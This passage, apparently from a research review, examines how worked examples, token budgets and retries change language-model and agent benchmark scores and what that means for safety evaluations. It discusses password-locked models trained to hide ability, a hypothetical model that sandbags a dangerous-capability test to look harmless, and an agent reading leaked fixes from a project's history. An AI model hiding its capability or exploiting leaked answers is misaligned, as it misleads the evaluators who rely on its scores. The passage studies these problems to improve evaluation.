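p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D)

An example in the prompt can affect both the model's reasoning and its final answer. To keep the example from directly affecting the answer, the program removed it after the model had reasoned but before it answered. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the model still did worse than with no example. At least part of the loss therefore occurs during the reasoning.

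They got better results by turning the example into advice. The model first compares the example question with the new one, then writes down which parts of the old solution should transfer, and then solves the new problem seeing only this analysis. Accuracy on AIME rose above the zero-shot score, for instance from 34% to 48% with GPT-4.1. Some versions also had the model revise its reasoning several times, so part of their gain may come from the extra computation.

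### Examples that mostly fix the format

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect in ordinary instruction-following models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and Meta's Llama 3 series. On two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, the models were about as accurate with eight worked examples as with none, or slightly less accurate.

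The examples had looked useful on GSM8K because of a scoring error. Standard evaluation programs took the last number in the model's output as its answer. The model was supposed to put its answer in a box, a piece of mathematical notation, but without examples it often wrote other numbers after the box, so the programs marked correct solutions as wrong. A model given examples tended to finish with the answer, as the examples did. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the boxed number, the zero-shot scores rose above all the others.

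To find out which part of the examples had helped, they went back to the old scoring program and replaced parts of the text with "xxx". Some of the benefit remained when they replaced the questions and solutions but kept the phrase "So the answer is", so an example with no mathematics in it could still raise the score. The benefit disappeared when they replaced that phrase too.

With the scoring corrected, more sophisticated ways of choosing examples didn't help the strong models either. Cheng and colleagues tried seven selection methods, including choosing at random, by similarity and for variety, and the rare improvements over zero-shot were around 0.2 points. Examples with solutions written by stronger models worked better than those with the traditional short solutions, but only occasionally beat zero-shot.

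Weaker models did gain substantially from examples, even after the correction. These were Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters and two older models with seven billion, Llama 2 and the first Qwen. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these models lack reasoning patterns that newer ones learned in training. Size alone doesn't determine whether examples help, because the newer Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters did best without them.

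The 35-point loss with three examples is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' view that strong models ignore examples. They base this view partly on the largest Qwen2.5, which did about as well when random "XXX" strings replaced half the text. Perhaps models can easily disregard short solutions to school problems, but not pages of reasoning about a similar competition problem. The long solutions also fill much more of the prompt, and neither study separates the effects of length and content.

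Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, also report that examples lowered accuracy, this time on a very simple task. The model reads the commentary of a penalty shootout with altered rules, such as a point for every miss, and names the winner. They compared three solved examples with none on 14 models, most from 2024 and 2025. But the comparison isn't fair, because they used all the questions for the zero-shot test and drew both the examples and the new question from the harder half for the other test. That difference alone could explain the lower scores.

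### From single answers to agents

In all these mathematics and science tests, the model reads one question and writes one answer. The question contains everything the model needs except general knowledge. A good example can show a method or a format, but a strong model may not need either.

For agents, however, examples may still supply facts that the model can't work out for itself, even when it no longer needs help with planning. The knife agent could not tell from general knowledge which command cleans a knife in ALFWorld, and an office agent can't deduce the quirks of software it has never used. An unsuitable example could also do more harm to an agent, which may copy a bad step early on and then act from the wrong place for the rest of the task. But the environment responds to an agent's actions, so the agent has a chance to notice a bad step, unlike a model writing a single answer.

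The results for reasoning models therefore suggest that the gain from showing a procedure in examples will shrink, and may become a loss. They provide little evidence about the gain from including information about the environment.

### Current models on an unfamiliar map

More recent work shows that examples can still help current models a great deal, at least when those models have little or no opportunity to reason before answering. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, used an artificial task that no model could have learned in advance:

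1. The program arranges 16 fruits at random on a four-by-four grid, which the model never sees. (Other versions use different grids.)
2. It takes a random walk across the grid and lists the fruits it passes, between 48 and 80 of them. Neighbours in the list are neighbours on the grid.
3. It gives six pairs of fruits in which the second lies two steps to the right of the first, without stating the rule.
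4. The model has to name the fruit two steps to the right of a new one.

In this experiment, a demonstration is a complete solved problem of the same kind, but with the fruits arranged differently. Copying its answer therefore doesn't help, and the demonstration is useful only for showing how to use the list and the pairs.

Matsutani and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2026 with 0, 2, 8 and 32 demonstrations, using 300 problems per setting. They set the reasoning effort to "none" for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus and to "low" for Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, and limited replies to 16 tokens. Accuracy rose substantially with more demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations.

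Part of this gain comes from ruling out fruits that already appear in the prompt. The six pairs use 12 fruits and the question uses a thirteenth, so only three fruits can be the answer. A model that guesses among those three will be right a third of the time without using the grid. With more demonstrations, the models chose one of the three more often, which shows that they learned to rule out the others.

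The shortcut doesn't explain the whole gain. Among answers that named one of the three remaining fruits, accuracy also rose with more demonstrations and exceeded one third, especially for the commercial models. Shuffling the list of fruits in the new problem, which destroys the information about neighbours but still allows elimination, clearly lowered the commercial models' scores.

Matsutani and colleagues examined the internal vectors of three smaller Qwen3 models. They trained a probe, a simple function that reads information from these vectors, to tell which fruits were neighbours. The probe worked equally well with 0 and 32 demonstrations, so the models had already inferred much of the map without any. Erasing this information from the vectors hurt predictions more with 16 demonstrations than with none, relative to erasing random directions. The increase was statistically significant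 in 12 of 15 combinations of model and grid. The demonstrations seem to have helped these models use information they already had.

This is a plausible reason for examples to help a strong agent too. But the experiment gave the models almost no room to reason, and a model that can write out the grid step by step may not need the demonstrations. The same gain may therefore not appear in an agent that thinks before each action.

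Matsutani and colleagues also tested open-weight models on Mind2Web, the collection of recorded sessions on real websites. The share of correct steps rose as they added examples, even though they chose the examples at random from other websites. The models predicted each step from a correct record of the previous ones, so an early mistake couldn't affect later steps as it can for a real agent. The improvement shows that examples can help without coming from a similar website, whereas the ALFWorld agents' scores collapsed when their examples came from the wrong type of task. One likely reason is that every Mind2Web step uses the same few actions (clicking, typing and selecting), so even a random example shows the required format.

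### Models before instruction training

Examples matter differently for base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian technology company Yandex evaluated its own base model and several others, and found that the quality and length of the examples could change reasoning scores substantially. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, examples with longer reasoning generally gave better results, though the size of the effect differed between models.

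On harder problems, the examples could limit how long the model reasoned, so Yandex removed them. The company tested some models both ways on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems:

| Base model | One worked example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4% | 34.7% |

The three models look equally good with one example but are almost 26 points apart without it. Yandex also switched from always choosing the most probable next token to random sampling, so the missing example may not explain the whole gap. Still, the table shows how an evaluator could reach opposite conclusions about whether two models differ.

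The strongest models overall aren't always the best without examples. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which has more than three times as many parameters as Yandex's model, scored 38.1% with one example and close to zero on the reasoning tests without any. A base model may continue the prompt unsuitably when nothing shows it what kind of text should follow. Assistants rarely have this problem, so the result is more relevant to testing during development than to finished agents.

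### Strong agents in familiar and unfamiliar environments

For finished agents, the gain from examples tends to shrink as the model improves, but gains measured in percentage points exaggerate this trend. In the ALFWorld tests by Sarukkai and colleagues, retrieved trajectories added 69 points for GPT-4.1-mini and only 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without examples, Claude failed only 11% of the tasks, so it had little room to improve. The examples removed about 84% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures and 45% of Claude's, a smaller but still substantial reduction.

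Whether a capable agent needs help also depends on what it can find out for itself. AppWorld lets the agent look up the documentation for every command, and filling the prompt with fixed training examples barely helped DeepSeek-V3.1 on Test-N. In *ClawsBench*, which simulates office software, every model failed almost all the tasks until the prompt included written guidance on the tools and on how to work. A stronger model may plan better, but it still can't use a tool properly if it gives up before learning how the tool works.

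Written guidance of this kind, often called a skill file, is the main alternative to showing an agent whole trajectories. It resembles the method in *From Harm to Help*, which turned harmful examples into useful advice. But lessons that agents write themselves have worked less well, and in *More Memory, Worse Agents* they usually helped less than stored trajectories.

The two results may differ because of what the summary leaves out. A mathematical solution loses little when a model reduces it to a method, since the new problem has its own numbers. A trajectory also contains exact commands and the environment's replies, and a short summary can easily drop a detail that the next agent needs. The source of the advice probably matters too, because the people who wrote the trajectories and manuals knew how the tools worked, whereas an agent that writes its own rules may record a misunderstanding.

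## When does an evaluation understate what a model can do?

Safety evaluators test whether anybody could use a model to do serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network, so they care about the highest score a capable user could reach. That may be well above the score in an ordinary test. AISI says it studies elicitation because evaluators may otherwise underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get out of a model. An agent that completes a harmful task shows that the model can do it with that setup, but one that fails might still succeed with a different setup.

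### From failure to absence

To conclude that a model lacks an ability, an evaluator has to rule out all the setups that the relevant users could build, including those with better demonstrations. As before, S(M, e, B) is the score of model M under setup e on benchmark B. Suppose concern begins at a score of τ, and let E be the set of setups within those users' reach. The model is a concern if

max over e′ in E of S(M, e′, B) ≥ τ

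One score above τ from any setup in E settles the question. A score below τ clears the model only if

S(M, e, B) + gap < τ

where the gap is the elicitation gap over E. Nobody can run every setup, so the evaluator needs an argument that the gap is small enough.

That argument depends on who the users are and what they can do. Some have solved examples of the harmful task or can produce them. Some can make many attempts and tell which one worked, and some can retrain the model. Time also matters, because every method published after the test enlarges E. The argument also assumes that the test's tasks resemble the harmful one and that the model is trying to do well.

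### One model on both sides of the line

AppWorld's errands are harmless, but the GPT-4o results show how much the choice of examples can matter. Suppose a success rate of 60% on Test-N were high enough to cause concern. The last column uses the earlier calculation of how many tasks GPT-4o solved at least once, which assumes two runs per task.

| Examples in the prompt | Success rate | Verdict at 60% | Solved at least once in two runs |
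|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | safe | 48% |
| One fixed, handwritten | 50.6% | safe | 61% |
| Two chosen as a set | 65.8% | over the line | 70% |

A confidence interval for the score with the fixed example reflects only the chance involved in which tasks ended up in the test. It doesn't account for the choice of examples, which moved the score by 15 points. If the 168 tasks were independent, the 95% interval around 50.6% would run from about 43% to 58%, entirely below the line. (The tasks come in groups of three variants, so the real uncertainty is larger.) An evaluator who stopped at the fixed example might therefore be too sure of the verdict.

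GPT-4o would also pass the threshold without better examples if the user could try each task twice, since it solved about 61% of the tasks at least once in two attempts with the fixed example. This assumes that the user can recognise a success and that a failed attempt has few consequences. Both assumptions are reasonable for someone debugging a program at home, but less so for someone attacking a network, because its owner may notice the first attempt.

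Reaching 65.8% took little expertise but a lot of infrastructure, especially the 147 training tasks with an automatic checker. A person planning something harmful would rarely find a ready-made set of practice tasks, and practising might be expensive or dangerous, so they might get no further than the middle row. But if one group builds a pool of trajectories and publishes it, everybody else can use it.

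Evaluators can allow for untested setups by flagging any model that scores within a safety margin below the threshold. A margin of 10 points would have been just enough to flag the model from its score with the fixed example, but its zero-shot score would have required a margin of about 25 points. Worse setups need larger margins, and an evaluator who has tried only one setup can't tell from the score how good that setup is.

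### Testers as stand-ins for users

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains when a test result can serve as an upper limit on what users could do with a model. The evaluator has a "red team" stand in for the users of concern and try to get the most dangerous performance it can out of the model. The result is an upper limit if the red team is at least as capable as those users. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model. It doesn't match the whole community of open-source developers, but it can read whatever that community publishes, so it can keep up with terrorists who rely on the same publications.

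This comparison of skill and labour works for a fixed situation. As methods improve, the developer has to repeat the tests periodically, which only helps if the developer can still respond to the results. A company that keeps the model on its own secure servers can restrict access after a worrying result. Once the weights are public or stolen, it can't, so it would have had to forecast the improvement before release.

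A new pool of demonstration trajectories can improve an old model's performance for every user, but repeating an evaluation will detect the improvement only if the testers use that pool or one at least as good. An evaluator who tries one handwritten example on AppWorld measures only what the model can do for users who would go no further. A motivated group could probably go further, as a few researchers did with a public benchmark.

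Examples from human experts don't necessarily give the highest score. Redwood Research points out that agents approach some tasks differently from people. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. A model that imitated a human demonstration might therefore do worse than one following its own strategy.

### Early estimates of the gap

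To set a safety margin, evaluators need to know roughly how much scores usually rise with better elicitation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, made an early estimate in 2024 using 195 fairly easy tasks from 12 families, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering difficult science questions with web access. Nobody had used these tasks to develop the agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point the scores had levelled off.

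The study followed GPT-4 from its raw state through OpenAI's post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, and then through METR's own improvements:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, basic program, with a few-shot demonstration | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4 as released in June 2023, basic program | 30 ± 6% |
| The same release, with more tools and a choice among actions | 38 ± 6% |

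In the last row, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and the program took the one that a second model rated highest. METR had trained that second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

METR reports that post-training raised the score by 26 points, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate agent program. METR's own improvements added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model much more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. But outsiders can easily reduce its performance, as two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

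METR's study provides little evidence about how demonstrations affect scores. The base model's agent needed a demonstration to show it how an agent behaves, so even its 5% score was not zero-shot. METR spent only a day or two on that prompt and thought a better one might have raised the score. It did not compare different demonstrations for the released model, so it could not have detected a difference like the 15-point one in AppWorld between a fixed example and selected ones.

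Other features of the study could have biased the estimate in either direction. For some task families, METR kept the tasks only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had some success on them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. But the tasks weren't especially dangerous, and OpenAI had probably put less work into making GPT-4 good at dangerous tasks, so outsiders may have had more room to improve its performance on those.

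### Examples measured in training compute

AISI's comparison of elicitation with a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute appears to go back to Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted a common unit for techniques that people had tested on different benchmarks, and defined the compute-equivalent gain as

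C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train a model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. All the scores come from published papers rather than new experiments. Many of the resulting figures are lower limits because they come from cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it.

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase, so five and twenty are not the ends of a range. Epoch AI's summary, which has the same title as the paper, uses the wording "5 to 20x" and applies it to "some" techniques.

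Only two of the fourteen techniques that Davidson and colleagues analysed involved solved examples in the prompt. These were ordinary few-shot prompting and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples also show the reasoning. The other techniques included web browsing, fine-tuning on better data, and generating many answers and choosing one.

The evidence for few-shot prompting comes from OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model from 2020. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the version with 6.7 billion parameters did better with examples than the version with 175 billion did without any. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about 26 times (175 / 6.7) as much training compute. On two other benchmarks, one about everyday physics and one about questions in a conversation, the estimated benefit of examples was equivalent to only about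 2 times as much compute. In the physics comparison, the larger model also had one example, so that estimate measures the benefit of more examples over one.

Davidson and colleagues note that a training-compute equivalent can be high because extra training compute does little for the benchmark, so a value of 26 doesn't necessarily mean a large improvement. That may have happened here, since a larger base model may do just as badly as a smaller one when no example shows what the test expects. Assistants rarely have this problem, so none of these figures shows how much a current agent would gain from better examples.

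Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin at a lower level of capability than the one evaluators consider dangerous. They argue that many of the techniques are cheap, so a wide range of people could discover and use them after a model's release. This argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### Measurements from 2026

More recent tests give different impressions of the gap because they vary different parts of the setup. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) examined whether METR's general-purpose programs were holding models back. METR measures tasks by how long a human expert needs to do them, and reports an agent's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a given rate, such as half the time. Sceptics had suggested that Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products would reach much longer horizons because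 the companies had optimised them for their own models.

In METR's tests, neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex clearly outperformed METR's own programs. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each product came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, about what one would expect from two equal programs. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more complicated program in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR thinks the products may suit work in which a person checks in regularly. In its tests, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply.

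These results seem to conflict with the SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5, which were almost ten points higher in Claude Code than in a standardised harness. A specialised product adds less when the program it is compared with already suits the model, and METR doesn't use one program for every model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff choose and adjust a program on a small set of development tasks before they run the main test.

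AISI found a much larger effect in *More compute, more capability* when it varied the number of tokens an agent could use. On a set of short cybersecurity tasks, the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. In a longer exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget under 30 million tokens.

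AISI attributes this to task length. The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens an agent needs for it, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a limit that was generous for last year's models may hide more of what this year's models can do.

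More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI found the largest gains in work that an agent can check as it goes, such as running code or testing an attack. METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. The two findings are compatible because METR started from a higher limit than AISI's 2.5 million and used different tasks and a model from 2025.

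Neither organisation varied the examples in these tests, so the results can't show how much performance would improve with better ones. AISI also said that, in its earlier cybersecurity results, it couldn't precisely separate the agent program's contribution from the model's.

Demonstrations can use up much of an agent's token limit. An AppWorld trajectory has about 8,000 tokens, and the model rereads it at every step. In its 2024 study, METR counted the entire prompt each time when it plotted token use. Counted that way, a single trajectory would use up a limit of 500,000 tokens in about 62 steps, even without counting the agent's own work. An evaluator who adds examples without raising such a limit may see lower scores on long tasks and wrongly conclude that the model has nothing to gain from examples.

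### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

In all of these tests, nobody knows the highest score the model could have reached. To check an elicitation method properly, researchers need a model that they know has the ability being tested. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training them to perform well only when the prompt contained a password.

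By one definition, a model has an ability if at least one "reasonable" prompt brings it out, even if other prompts don't. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the ability. For translating French words, a prompt that tells the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French dictionary isn't. Failures therefore can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability, since there may always be a reasonable prompt that nobody has tried.

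For the mathematics experiments, researchers trained a competent seven-billion-parameter model to give good answers when the prompt began and ended with a password, the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They trained it to imitate a much weaker model's answers when the password was missing or replaced with a different sentence. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

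The researchers put between one and ten solved mathematics problems in the prompt, but accuracy stayed essentially at the level of the weak model. Two simple jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions, also failed to raise accuracy.

Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, worked far better. After training on a single good solution, repeated many times, the model often recovered most of its hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as mathematics and programming. One solved problem is too little to teach mathematics, so the training must have released an ability the model already had. Recovering performance on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information.

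The same solved problem can therefore be useless in the prompt but very effective as training data. Examples in the prompt helped GPT-4o on AppWorld far more than they helped the locked model, probably because GPT-4o lacked information that a trajectory can supply. The locked model already had the ability it needed, but it had learned to answer badly whenever the password was missing, and a solved problem in the prompt doesn't remove that habit.

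The failure of few-shot prompting isn't a general result, though. Greenblatt and colleagues used few-shot prompting to check the lock, and they warn that their models are a poor test of prompting methods. For the multiple-choice questions, they had trained the model to ignore a correct example in the prompt. Examples might work better against a different lock, and their effect might differ again when an ability is hidden for other reasons.

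The quality of the demonstrations also limited how much ability fine-tuning could recover. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, the locked model did better than the weaker model but often stayed well below its own hidden level of performance, no matter how many answers they added. They point out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 safety evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If nobody can demonstrate a task as well as the model could do it, a low score after fine-tuning may reflect the quality of the demonstrations rather than the limits of the model's ability.

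Reinforcement learning often recovered most of the ability when the researchers lacked good demonstrations but could recognise a correct answer. It worked less well when the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards, so abilities hidden in other ways could be harder to recover.

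How much these results matter to an evaluator again depends on who will use the model. People with the weights can fine-tune it, as can customers of a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, but people who can reach it only through a chat window can't. A test that relies on prompts alone may therefore be adequate for chat users but greatly understate what the others can get the model to do.

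Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that a model performs as well as it can, either. Redwood Research describes a developer who has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the rest. A model that wanted to appear harmless might deliberately underperform on only one task, such as secretly cooperating with another AI system. If that task is in the test half, training never penalises the underperformance. To trust the test results, the developer would need some reason to think that a model that underperforms in the test would also have underperformed in training.

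### Published claims without the setup

Readers can judge how much a failure means only if the evaluator describes the setup. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of safety reports from around the time of Claude Opus 4, lists several ways companies' tests made models look weaker than they were. Some models lacked crucial tools, some gave up too early, and some formatted their answers incorrectly. The critique also criticizes Google DeepMind for not stating its thresholds or what would change its mind. Without a threshold, nobody can tell whether a 15-point error in the score would have mattered.

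Academic papers leave out even more. In *Frontier Lag*, which first appeared in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. They could get the full text of about a quarter of them. The table shows how often those papers reported each part of the setup, among papers to which it applied:

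| Part of the setup | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Whether the model could use tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Many readers see only the abstract, but abstracts mentioned the reasoning mode in just 2.2% of the relevant cases. The share of papers that described every applicable setting rose slowly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. About half of the abstracts stated conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested.

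Several small shortcomings in a setup can add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if each of nine settings preserved 90% of a model's performance, and the effects were independent, only 39% would remain. They also give an illustrative example in which a score on a set of software-engineering tasks falls from 80.8% to 9.9% over nine steps. Six of those steps are estimates based on other comparisons, and the three measured steps also involve a change of model.

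Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the experiments, so their audit can't show how many published failures would become successes with better elicitation. They recorded whether a paper named its prompting strategy, but did not separately record which examples the researchers used. Two papers could both report testing GPT-4o on AppWorld with few-shot prompting, yet reach opposite conclusions at the 60% threshold because one used a fixed example and the other used a selected pair.

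## When does a score obtained with examples overstate what a model can do?

GPT-4o completed 65.8% of the Test-N tasks on AppWorld with two trajectories selected as examples in its prompt. That figure overstates what the model can do only when someone applies it to other conditions, such as an agent with no trajectories to draw on. It can also mislead in a comparison with a model that had worse examples, or none.

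### Guidance from earlier attempts at the same task

The agents on AppWorld and ALFWorld drew on pools of solutions to other tasks. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReGE*, used attempts at the very task on which they then tested the agent:

1. The model attempts the task four times from the same starting state.
2. The same model, acting as a "coach", reads shortened records of the four attempts, along with any files or answers they produced, and writes a step-by-step plan. Nobody tells it which attempts succeeded.
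3. The program resets the environment, and the model tries again with the plan in its prompt. Only this attempt counts towards the score.

The plan is written advice rather than a trajectory, but it can contain the answer, because the coach is instructed to give a final answer and a way to check it if the records support one.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the plan raised the number that OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna completed from 37 (41.6%) to 50 (56.2%). The other benchmarks were Spider2-Lite (database queries), AndroidWorld (phone apps) and BrowseComp-Plus (research questions about a fixed collection of documents). Across all four, the average gain was 9.9 percentage points for gpt-5.6-luna and 8.8 for Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5.

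Most of the gain came from tasks that the model had already solved in some of its earlier attempts. The table shows gpt-5.6-luna's success rate without and with the plan:

| Benchmark | All four earlier attempts failed | Some succeeded | All four succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0% → 9.4% | 51.4% → 73.0% | 90.0% → 100% |
| Spider2-Lite | 0% → 0% | 52.3% → 72.7% | 98.3% → 100% |
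| AndroidWorld | 9.8% → 10.6% | 57.6% → 75.0% | 93.7% → 91.3% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 5.1% → 7.6% | 43.9% → 91.8% | 97.0% → 99.6% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, only about a fifth of the questions had a mix of successes and failures, but they account for more than four-fifths of the improvement. The improvement on Terminal-Bench is less concentrated in such tasks. Of the 13 additional tasks, eight had mixed results, three had four failures and two had four successes.

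In a further experiment with claude-sonnet-5, about three-quarters of the gain was available from the earlier answers alone. On 300 BrowseComp-Plus questions, the model scored 74.7% without a plan and 75.7% with a plan that the coach wrote without seeing any earlier attempt. The score was 85.0% when the coach saw only the final answers from the four attempts, and 88.3% when it saw the full records.

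In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must recover a database from its write-ahead log, a file of recent changes that has been scrambled with a one-byte key. In earlier attempts, claude-sonnet-5 worked out the key (0x42), and the coach copied it into the plan. In another attempt, the agent opened the database before making a backup and lost the log, so the plan also included an instruction to back up both files first. In the final attempt, the agent followed this advice, checked the key, recovered 11 records and passed all seven tests. A demonstration from a different recovery task could have shown the agent how to look for a key, but it would not have contained the key itself.

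The plan can also help when there is no answer to copy. In an AndroidWorld task, the agent must open a web page stored on the phone, collect five numbers and multiply them. All four earlier attempts ran out of steps, but two had found that a long press on the file brings up a menu for opening it in the browser. With that information, the agent reached the page, read the numbers itself and finished in 19 of its 22 steps.

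### A user who can retry and a user who can't

The 56.2% score is fair for a user who can let an agent try five times, as someone with a stubborn software problem easily can. The model received no outside help in ReGE, since it had found the key itself, but ReGE uses about five times the tokens of a single attempt.

But a user who can also recognise a correct result doesn't need the plan. That user can run the model four times and keep the attempt that worked:

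| Benchmark (gpt-5.6-luna) | One attempt | Four attempts, one chosen by a judge model | ReGE | At least one of four succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.6% | 54.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Spider2-Lite | 59.3% | 63.7% | 66.7% | 75.6% |
| AndroidWorld | 53.8% | 57.9% | 58.8% | 64.0% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 64.1% | 74.0% | 76.6% | 76.1% |

On three of the four benchmarks, plain retries with a reliable check beat ReGE by 5 to 9 points. Even without such a check, having a judge model choose among the four attempts gave gpt-5.6-luna an average gain of 7.7 of ReGE's 9.9 points. (It did less for claude-sonnet-5, with 3.8 of 8.8 points.)

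Like relevant examples on AppWorld, the plan mostly made success more repeatable. Liang and colleagues ran claude-sonnet-5 on 35 Spider2-Lite tasks with mixed records, three times with the plan and three times without it. With the plan, the number solved all three times rose from 9 to 21, while the number solved at least once fell from 25 to 23.

For someone who gets only one attempt, the relevant figure is 41.6%. The database task shows why retries aren't always possible. The benchmark restored the log after the attempt that lost it, but with a real database and no backup, that mistake could have made recovery impossible.

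The 41.6% may be too low, because *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, with little change in their ranking. Earlier attempts might help an agent work around a faulty task, which isn't the ability the task was meant to test.

### Answers that reach the agent by accident

Liang and colleagues say openly that their guidance comes from the test tasks. Using test tasks this way is more dangerous when the evaluator doesn't know about it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found such a case in TAU-bench, a benchmark in which the agent handles requests from airline customers. The benchmark's official code included an agent with demonstrations, and the file of demonstrations contained tasks from the test set. They discovered this only after spending about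 $1,000 on the evaluation, when they used a language model to search the agents' records. They then withdrew the results.

The withdrawn scores are still in the public archive. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) compares them with scores from another scaffold, which did not have the leaked examples, on the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database. GPT-4.1 scored 51% with the leaked examples and 29% in the other scaffold, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 22% with them and 38% in the other scaffold. The nine models that ran in both scaffolds averaged only about two points higher with the leaked examples, but GPT-4.1 moved from eighth place to second.

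The two scaffolds differ in other ways, and each score comes from one or two runs, so we can't tell how much of the difference in scores is due to the leak. The scores do show that an evaluator can't detect a leak by looking for implausibly high scores, or correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's score.

AppWorld seems to be free of this problem because it keeps the three variants of each test scenario together. If one variant were in the example pool, it would nearly reveal how to solve the other two. According to *ProST* (2025), the benchmark has 750 tasks from 250 scenarios, or three per scenario. *ExpHarness* (2026) gives 56 scenarios for the 168 tasks in Test-N and 139 for the 417 in Test-C, which is also three per scenario. All three variants of a test scenario are therefore in the test set, and none can be in the pool.

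If the designers had instead assigned individual tasks at random, with the same number (165) in the training and development pool, about 39% of the test tasks would have had at least one sibling in that pool, because the chance that both siblings fall outside it is about 0.78², or 61%.

Test-C is stricter still because, according to *Toolcompass* (2026), every task in it needs Amazon or Gmail and no training task needs either. Gupta and colleagues' gain of 15.2 points on Test-N therefore came from resemblance between different scenarios, which demonstrations are meant to exploit. Their gain of 5.1 points on Test-C better indicates how much the same pool would help an agent with unfamiliar apps.

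An agent can also find the answer outside its examples. In SWE-bench and its successor SWE-bench Pro, the agent fixes faults in real software projects, but the copies of those projects contained later versions of the code, including the fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes how an agent could read the fix with an ordinary command for viewing a project's history. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that when researchers blocked this route, 186 of one model's successes became failures, while only 15 failures became successes. Other models' results hardly changed, so the leak also distorted comparisons between models.

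Sometimes the task description contains the answer. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) cites an analysis of SWE-bench which found that, in 32.67% of successful attempts, the problem text or its comments contained the correct code or a direct pointer to it.

Leaked answers seem to matter most on difficult tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed tasks it identified as contaminated and recalculated the scores of the ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified. On tasks that take a person one to four hours, every score fell by more than 20% of its original value, compared with less than 10% on shorter tasks. This makes sense because a model gains nothing from seeing the answer to a problem it could have solved anyway. But removing tasks also changes the mix of tasks that remain, so contamination may not explain the whole fall.

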